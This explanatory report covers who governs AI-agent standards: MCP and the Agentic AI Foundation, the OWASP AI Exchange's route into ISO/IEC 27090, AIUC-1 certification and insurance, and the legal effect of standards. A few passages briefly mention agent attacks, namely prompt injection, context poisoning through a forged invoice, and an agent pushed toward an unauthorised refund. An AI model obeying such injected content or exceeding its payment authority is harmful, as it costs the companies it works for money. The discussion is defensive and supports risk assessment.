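Protocols also standardize terms, because developers who build to one tend to pick up its names for tools, tasks and permissions. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded within the Linux Foundation. Under the announced arrangement, the Agentic AI Foundation handles money and membership, while each project keeps control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

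| Who | What they decide | How they get there |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's Governing Board | Budget, recruitment of members, approval of new projects | Mostly through member companies |
| Its Technical Committee | Requirements for new projects, and review of proposed ones | One representative for each of the eight Platinum members |
| Its seven working groups | Nothing directly. They send proposals to the two bodies above | Open to members of every tier |
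| MCP's core maintainers | Changes to the specification, by vote | As individuals, on merit |
| MCP's two lead maintainers | They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove core maintainers | As individuals |

*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) is the source for the details of the foundation's own bodies. Nalley chairs the foundation's board and works for AWS. Companies in the top tier get a say in which projects the foundation accepts. They have no formal say over the wording of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because its rules reserve no seats for companies and a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role. However, the companies employ many of the maintainers, including David Soria Parra of Anthropic, one of the two people with a veto, and Nick Cooper of OpenAI, a core maintainer.

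Suppose the company wanted MCP to require records of tool calls, which the June 2025 version only recommended. Anyone can propose such a change by opening an issue on GitHub, under the process that Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced that July. A maintainer has to sponsor the proposal, and the core maintainers vote on it. A lead maintainer can veto it but has to explain why in public. The foundation's board can't order the change, even unanimously.

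A proposal might first go through one of the working groups of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP's charter template for these groups, silence counts as consent. To block a proposal, a member must object in writing and either offer an alternative or explain what would resolve the objection. If the group can't reach consensus, it votes, and half the active members make a quorum. Routine matters need a simple majority. If that means a majority of those voting, four people could settle a routine matter in a group with twelve active members, because six make a quorum. This process takes less effort than an ISO committee's, but it can't commit thirty countries to a definition.

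The Agentic AI Foundation grew from 146 members in February to more than 250 by August, when Google's Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) moved there from elsewhere in the Linux Foundation, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Its terms aren't fully settled. Its executive director, Mazin Gilbert, told Axios there was "a big difference between an open protocol and open standard". On the same day, the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) called A2A an "open standard" from the first line on. A2A is a voluntary specification with a stable version and many users, and no national standards body has voted on it.

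### The December 2026 consortium

In December 2026 Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and the workplace software company Notion published a joint letter under the name Interoperable Context. They want to let customers move their "context", such as documents, instructions and preferences, from one maker's agent to another's. They commit to adopting and extending existing standards, including MCP, and to developing new ones together where none exist. Other companies can ask to join the working group.

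This adds very little to governance so far. The letter names no risks and contains no rules on who decides, where drafts will appear or how the group relates to the Agentic AI Foundation, which OpenAI and Microsoft also back.

The letter gives another meaning to "context", a word that security teams already use. In OWASP's "Memory & Context Poisoning" entry, context is whatever information the agent is working with, and the entry covers it together with memory. The four companies separate the two, and write that users may reasonably expect memories and conversation histories to stay private within one platform. A company that moved "its context" to a new invoice agent could therefore leave a false supplier record behind in the old agent's memory but carry over a shared folder that contains a forged invoice. Someone who had read only the letter might not think to check the folder.

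### From the AI Exchange into formal standards

Community text can also enter a formal standard, and the AI Exchange is the best-documented attempt in this field. OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* gives the project's position as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". The project's founder, Rob van der Veer, was already a Dutch representative in the JTC 21 working group that writes security requirements for the EU AI Act. That group also works with ISO on ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems. At first, van der Veer simply brought the Exchange's material with him, free of copyright and attribution requirements.

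Van der Veer (2024) told OWASP's board in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* that this had two weaknesses: OWASP's involvement depended entirely on one person, and some participants didn't take OWASP seriously because it wasn't an official standards body. In January 2024, OWASP applied to become a liaison organisation, and the European members approved it in a six-week vote. For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP could now read drafts, contribute text and send people to meetings. It still had no vote, but its comments carried the organisation's name. OWASP has since set up a group to work with ISO as well. OWASP's *ISO Liaison Working Group* describes the group as a bridge between practitioners' guidance and ISO's policy frameworks.

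In February 2025, van der Veer reported in *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025) that the Exchange's framework had been successfully contributed to both the AI Act security standard and ISO/IEC 27090. The working group had approved the AI Act standard, which went out for consultation on 7 February. The ISO/IEC draft followed in April, and *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, lists it as open for public comment until 9 July. OWASP credits 17 of the Exchange's contributors with reviewing the AI Act standard in summer 2026, so it was evidently still under review then.

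It is harder to say how much of the Exchange's text is in either document. OWASP's *AI Exchange* claims on its front page that it "shaped" both, but that is the project's own account. Van der Veer, who founded the Exchange and is also co-editor of the AI Act standard, is well placed to know where a passage came from but has an interest in the answer. Giving the text away without asking for credit made it easier for committees to use, but it also means the finished standard needn't show which passages they took.

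The records show that OWASP won a formal right to contribute, that it did contribute, and that both drafts later moved on to wider consultation. They don't show whether the committees kept particular terms or controls, but an outsider could check by comparing a draft with a dated copy of the Exchange. DIN sells the ISO/IEC draft from €74.40.

Even if the committees kept much of the Exchange's material, the two documents would affect companies differently. ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance, according to its title, while the AI Act standard sets security requirements. Neither was written specifically for agents. The Exchange's agent material is probably too recent to have influenced the ISO/IEC draft much, because the contributor who leads that work took it on in 2026, after the public comment period had closed.

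### Who keeps the text current

Open projects attract contributors more reliably than they attract maintainers. The AI Exchange credits 83 people from 25 countries, but its leadership team has three members, and many of the others are listed for a single section or a round of corrections. The liaison was supposed to reduce the dependence on van der Veer. But when OWASP's board decided in mid-2024 that it needed a project to coordinate all its relations with standards bodies, van der Veer asked not to be part of it, to leave time for the security work, and recruited two other candidates.

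The Agentic AI Foundation has faced the same problem in software. Surtani (2026), the foundation's chief technology officer, writes in *Catch Them Early* that a project with one maintainer and sudden popularity is in "the highest-risk position in open source". The foundation used to turn such projects away because it required large-scale use and a mix of maintainers. Since September it has let them in at a trial stage called Sandbox, where they get basic infrastructure but no funding. To move up, a project needs two unaffiliated organisations using it in production, contributions from at least two organisations over six months, and a written plan for growth. A project that hasn't applied to move up after twelve months faces a discussion about archiving it.

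Surtani admits that the two-organisation rule and the twelve-month limit are judgement calls. Similar rules would suit word lists too. People stop downloading a program when it breaks, but an abandoned crosswalk shows no visible fault even when its codes have changed meaning. A dated "archived" label would at least warn the reader.

### Rival word lists

Anyone can start a list of AI risks, so there are many. OWASP alone has one list for agents, another for language models, the longer agent taxonomy, the ten risks in its scoring system and the AI Exchange's catalogue of threats. In April 2026, OWASP, NIST, the CSA, CoSAI, the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and two other bodies formed MOSAIC to coordinate their guidance on AI security. Its first plans include a shared communication platform and common definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk".

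SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) argues that conflicting definitions lead to real incidents. It cites a survey in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to meet current threats, and 27% reported breaches linked to those gaps. Both figures concern skills, so they don't show that conflicting definitions have caused any breach. Better evidence comes from SANS instructors, whose students ask which framework to follow and hear different answers from sources they trust.

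Rival protocols sometimes merge. IBM's protocol for communication between agents became part of A2A in August 2025, a few months after Google launched A2A. Companies had a strong reason to want the merger, because agents that use different protocols can't hand work to each other until someone pays for custom software to connect them. Rival word lists make extra work mostly for readers, who have no say in whether the lists merge. MOSAIC's members have chosen to keep their documents separate but link them. OWASP's AI Exchange supplied a shared taxonomy for linking them, built on OpenCRE, an open-source platform that connects entries in different standards.

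Linking is the realistic choice, since none of these organisations is likely to give up its own list. But somebody has to check the links whenever a member changes a document. The three words MOSAIC wants to define first aren't specific to agents, so an agreed meaning for "rogue agent" probably won't come soon.

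## Who adopts voluntary standards, and do they reduce risk?

Companies often adopt a voluntary standard because someone they depend on wants them to. A customer can require a certificate before buying, an insurer can charge companies more if they lack one, and a legislature can offer legal protection to companies that follow a named standard. The most useful evidence on whether adopters then have fewer incidents comes from older fields such as cybersecurity.

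### From questionnaire to contract

Pressure to adopt a framework often starts with a questionnaire in which a company's purchasing team asks a vendor which frameworks it follows, for example before buying an invoice agent. NIST's frameworks are voluntary, but Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, writes that they frequently influence procurement standards and the expectations of financial supervisors. Dhiman also reports that the AI RMF is increasingly treated as an expected baseline by US agencies and in procurement processes. Neither gives figures. Pillsbury was offering to help clients comment on NIST's plans, so it had a reason to stress their importance.

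A contract can turn the vendor's answer into an obligation, but only if the buyer can check whether the vendor has met it. A promise to follow the AI RMF is hard to enforce because users of that framework choose among its outcomes. The buyer can much more easily enforce a promise to hold a current certificate that covers this agent and its payment tool, since the vendor is in breach on the day the certificate lapses. Even without such a clause, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider what published standards recommend.

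### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 shows how these pressures work for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, writes the standard. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces that month's edition. It has 51 active requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Example for the invoice agent |
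|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data it can reach to what its task needs (A003) |
| Security | 10 | Have a third party test it against prompt injection (B001) |
| Safety | 12 | Test it internally before major changes (C002) |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop it from making unauthorised tool calls (D003) |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs that help to explain an incident (E015) |
| Society | 2 | Guard against its use in cyberattacks (F001) |

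D003 matters most for an agent that can move money. AIUC's example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor would show how it authorises tools, what transaction limits it sets and what records it keeps. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. But human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplemental control, and the requirement to flag high-risk outputs for human review is optional. A certified invoice agent could therefore pay suppliers without anyone checking the payments.

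Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes the certification process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The vendor chooses which agents to put forward, usually starting with the riskiest. AIUC's staff look for gaps and help the vendor close them. AIUC then attacks the agent in simulated scenarios, and the auditor examines the evidence. Schellman says this typically takes four to eight weeks, after which AIUC issues the certificate.

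Other auditors have joined the scheme. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of policies, processes and operational controls, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a certificate lasts 12 months and depends on passing technical tests every quarter. Mindgard, which sells testing services, found no published procedure for handling a failed test, so a buyer who relies on the certificate should cover that in the contract.

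An agent can also change between tests. Suppose that a week after the audit, the vendor raises the invoice agent's payment limit from £5,000 to £50,000. The old test results wouldn't show whether the agent is safe at the new limit. AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent after changes like this one, and after changes to its model, instructions, tools or memory.

### Who checks the checker?

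*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, identifies three weaknesses in the certification. The vendor decides what to submit, so the certificate may not cover the tools a buyer uses. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Most seriously, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It also accredits the auditors, whereas outside organizations accredit the bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001.

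Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they have reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business.

The strength of that reply depends on how much AIUC would lose from a claim. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer but designs and prices policies for one, which pays the claims. AIUC reportedly earns a commission that may partly depend on how low losses are. Suppose a policy costs $100,000 a year and AIUC gets $15,000, plus a $5,000 bonus if claims are low. A $2 million claim would directly cost the insurer $2 million and AIUC only its $5,000 bonus. AIUC could also lose the insurer's future business, which might matter far more.

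Buyers should therefore ask for the test results as well as the certificate, although none of this shows that AIUC has certified an unsafe agent. They should also check the worst result, not just the average. Galdon Clavell and colleagues graded an early GPT-4 on its worst leakage rate because an average would have hidden how badly the model did under pressure.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest and acknowledges some of the limits. It warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence", and it told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate can't show whether a bank has configured an agent properly for its own use.

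### How insurers use the results

Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025) reports that the price and availability of AIUC's insurance depend on audit results. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". If a payment limit costs a vendor $10,000 a year to run and cuts its premium by $15,000, the vendor has a reason to add it even if no customer asks. The incentive only works if the insurer can tell which safeguards reduce claims, which is difficult because agents have a short claims history.

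Test results are a partial substitute for direct evidence that a standard reduces risk. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The company says the tests confirmed the agents' robustness, but its announcement doesn't give the number of failures.

Even a perfect score would leave some uncertainty about how often an agent fails. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent tests, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. For 5,835 tests, the limit is roughly 0.05%, or about 500 failures per million similar attempts. If the tests were split evenly, each category would have about 417, and the limit within one category would be about 0.7%. Attackers also look for cases that the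 tests missed, so failures in use could be more common.

Insurers don't yet sell much specialised cover for AI agents. *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry report that found most of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies never designed for autonomous systems. Insurers that cover agents without intending to are unlikely to ask about agent controls.

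*Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a separate policy for smaller companies as exclusions spread in standard cover. The article calls these "ISO exclusions", but ISO here appears to mean the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States and is unrelated to the International Organization for Standardization. A vendor could therefore hold an ISO certificate for its AI management and still have its AI losses excluded under ISO policy wording.

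Insurers also need a common way to classify losses. AIUC proposes to define an "AI incident" as any event in which AI causes or materially contributes to harms such as financial loss or unauthorised action. An agent's payment on a forged invoice would count. But NIST, NSA and CISA exclude prompt injection attacks from their term "control incident", so an insurer that used it to count claims would leave out one of the main ways an invoice agent can lose money.

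### The STAR registry

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced on 30 June that it would recognise AIUC-1 in its Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR) registry, a public list where cloud and AI providers describe their security and privacy controls. Listed companies with an AIUC-1 certificate can add an "AI Agent Trustmark" to their entry. The entry for UiPath, which makes automation software, shows AIUC-1 in this way (Cloud Security Alliance, *Listings for UiPath*, 2026).

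Listing AIUC-1 certificates in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry makes them easier to find, but the announcement describes no further test of the agent. The Alliance is also one of AIUC-1's technical contributors, so the listing isn't a fully independent endorsement. A buyer can use the registry to check that a vendor has a certificate, then ask the vendor which agent and tools it covers. A vendor with no trustmark in the registry may still be certified, because certified companies aren't necessarily in STAR.

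### Legal benefits for following a standard

The EU AI Act gives some voluntary standards legal effect. Under Article 40, if a high-risk AI system conforms to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the Act's requirements as far as the standard covers them. A standard qualifies only if the European Commission requested it, the European standards bodies adopted it, and the Commission then published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't by itself create this presumption.

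If the provider of an agent that assesses loan applicants followed a harmonised standard on cybersecurity, for example, the authorities would presume that the agent met the Act's cybersecurity requirements. The presumption wouldn't cover human oversight, and the authorities could overturn it with evidence that the agent was insecure. The provider may ignore the standard, but then has to show in some other way that the agent meets the requirements.

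The high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Because the supporting standards were late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to link the start to their availability. The agreement of May 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, set fixed dates instead, and the duties for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. This gives the drafters more time, but the standards may still not be ready when the duties begin. The Commission can fill a gap with its own "common specifications", which give a similar presumption.

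US states have used NIST's documents mainly as a defence for companies that have already broken a rule. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025, protects a company that substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework, but only if the company finds its own violation through an internal review. The law mostly targets intentional misuse, such as building AI to discriminate unlawfully, so it would rarely matter for an invoice agent that pays the wrong supplier.

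Colorado's original AI Act accepted the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence. Dhiman reports that the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

| Law | Text a company can follow | Benefit | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 40 | Harmonised standards listed in the Official Journal | A presumption that the system meets the requirements covered | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
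| Texas law of 2025 | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | A defence, if the company's own review finds the violation | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado's original law | AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 | A basis for a defence | Repealed and replaced in 2026 |

The Texas law leaves courts to decide what "substantially complies" means for a framework without pass-or-fail requirements. It also refers to the latest version of the profile, so NIST could change what the defence involves without a vote in Texas.

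### Why companies settle on the same terms

A shared term becomes more useful as more people use it. The label "goal hijack" helps a vendor's own staff even if no other vendor uses it, but when forty vendors use it, buyers can also compare their reports and insurers can combine their claims. Economists call this a network effect, and it can make a company choose the most popular list of risks over the best one.

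Suppose forty companies use list A. Its quality is worth 3 points to each, and each other company using the same list adds 0.1 points, so each company gets 3 + 39 × 0.1 = 6.9. List B's quality is worth 5 points, but nobody uses it. A company that switched alone would get only 5, so none has a reason to go first, even though each would get 8.9 if all forty switched. At least 21 would have to switch together to be better off, even if switching cost nothing.

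*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) analyses how an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard when companies are unsure what others will do. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that it survived because typists and manufacturers had already committed to it. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) replies that the evidence that a better keyboard existed was weak. So we can't conclude from a standard's survival that it is the best one, or that people are trapped with it.

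Crosswalks make it easier to switch lists. In the example, if a crosswalk preserved a share *c* of the benefit from the other 39 users, a company that moved alone to list B would get 5 + 3.9*c*. That exceeds 6.9 when *c* is above about 0.49, so a crosswalk that kept just over half the benefit would let companies switch one at a time. The drawback is that crosswalks also make it easier for many lists to stay in use, because each company loses less by using its own.

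For agent risks, settling on terms early is safest for names that are easy to change. A company can rename "goal hijack" in its next report, but changing the definition of an incident is much harder after insurers have priced policies on it for three years, because the old and new claims figures would not be comparable.

### What counts as adoption

"We use the AI RMF" could describe four quite different situations:

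| Claim | What the invoice agent's vendor has done | Evidence a buyer could request |
|---|---|---|
| Citing | Named the framework in a policy or sales document | The document |
| Mapping | Linked its own controls to the framework's entries | The crosswalk, with a reason for each link |
| Implementing | Put the controls into use | Settings, logs and test results |
| Being audited | Had someone else check the controls | The report, including its scope and date |

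A vendor can do the second without the third by mapping a payment limit that it never switched on. It can also do the third without the fourth. The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2024) asked 2,000 businesses about Cyber Essentials, a scheme covering five basic areas of security. About 3% said they adhered to it, but roughly a fifth reported technical controls in all five areas. Counting only the businesses that said they adhered would have missed most of those with the controls, though the larger figure is self-reported.

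Claims about who adopts AI standards are often less precise. Dhiman calls the AI RMF "widely adopted", and Pillsbury writes that many organisations treat it as their guide, but neither distinguishes between the four situations.

AIUC-1's consortium is a group that supports the standard, so its size doesn't show how many agents have a certificate. Schellman reported more than 60 security leaders in the consortium, Mindgard more than 100 and Sensiba more than 250, and the differences probably reflect growth. Mindgard also lists Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among companies "signing up early", but elsewhere it describes both as contributing technical expertise, which is different from passing an audit against the standard.

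### Do adopters have fewer incidents?

The announcements about AIUC-1 report tests, audits and insurance cover. They don't compare incidents at certified and uncertified companies, so they can't show that certification reduces harm. Cybersecurity standards have a longer record, and Cyber Essentials is a useful comparison because it also combines a short list of controls with certification.

The British government reports 92% fewer insurance claims from organisations with Cyber Essentials controls. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate and would probably have had fewer claims anyway, so certification wouldn't necessarily cut an average company's claims by as much.

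*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019), a technical study, avoids some of that problem. It examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit remotely with readily available tools, and compared what would happen in small companies' networks with and without the scheme's controls. The controls fully or partly dealt with nearly all the vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the controls work against common attacks when a company applies them properly, but it doesn't show how often certified companies keep them in place.

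*Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (Marsh McLennan, 2023) compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Companies that configured their systems securely were almost six times less likely to have an incident. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, helped noticeably only when companies used it for all their important access. A company that protected half its accounts could truthfully report using it and still get little benefit. These results are also correlations, and Marsh sells insurance services, but the results suggest that applying a control thoroughly can matter more than simply having it.

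The same is probably true of agents. A £5,000 limit per payment won't stop an invoice agent from making any number of £4,999 payments. Agents also differ from ordinary software in ways that could weaken the comparison. For example, an update can close a known hole in a server, but a model that resists one hidden instruction may still follow a reworded version.

Better reporting also makes it harder to tell whether a standard reduces risk. Suppose a company has ten near-misses a year and notices two. After it adopts a shared definition and starts reviewing logs, it has six and notices all of them. Its reported total triples while the real number falls by 40%. Studies therefore need a measure that doesn't depend on how closely the company looks for near-misses, such as money lost to wrong payments.

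To test fairly whether a standard reduces risk from agents, researchers would follow similar companies that adopted the same controls at different times. They would compare how incidents per million tool calls changed in early and late adopters, using one definition of an incident throughout, and record how quickly each company stopped an agent after an incident. AIUC could help because it has quarterly test results and an interest in insurance claims. Kvist told Fortune that AIUC would be "tracking, where does it go wrong". Publishing those figures, including the failures, would strengthen the case for AIUC-1 more than naming additional supporters.

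### Voluntary standards or binding rules

The case for voluntary standards is strongest where the buyer suffers the harm. A company that loses money when its invoice agent pays a fraudster has good reason to ask for payment limits, and the vendor has good reason to provide them. Private schemes can also keep up with the technology in a way that legislatures hardly can. AIUC updates its standard every quarter and, according to Mindgard, added a large set of controls for voice agents in January 2026 as those agents spread.

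Outside auditing seems to matter as well. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that joining ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits, reduced the time American factories spent in breach of air pollution law. This is encouraging for certification, although the factories were already subject to binding rules and government inspectors.

Binding rules have a stronger case than voluntary standards where the harm falls on third parties. If an agent breaks into another company's network, the victim never had a chance to ask for a certificate. Careless developers also have the least reason to volunteer for an audit. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the American chemical industry started after the Bhopal disaster, reduced pollution more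 slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside audits and no real penalties, so companies could benefit from its reputation without meeting its standards.

Legal requirements don't guarantee large reductions in risk either. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that US state laws requiring companies to report data breaches reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. The laws also produced public records of breaches, which voluntary reporting had not done reliably. A duty to report serious agent incidents could produce similar records without dictating which safeguards companies must use.

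The US government chose a voluntary approach for advanced models in 2026. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to new models before wider release. An earlier draft had a much longer review period, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). By 2 July, officials and the companies were negotiating voluntary standards on benchmarks, release timelines, and who should get access at home and abroad. The Financial Times reported that an announcement could come within a week.

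PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) reported in mid-September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body for testing and auditing. Developers still disagreed about who should evaluate models and how often. An industry body would have a conflict of interest like AIUC's if the companies it tested also paid for it and controlled its rules. A government tester would be more independent, but it would still need the companies' cooperation as long as access to the models was voluntary.

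Even a strong agreement on models would leave the companies that use agents to manage much of the risk. The same model could run an invoice agent that needs approval for every payment or one that can empty the company's account.
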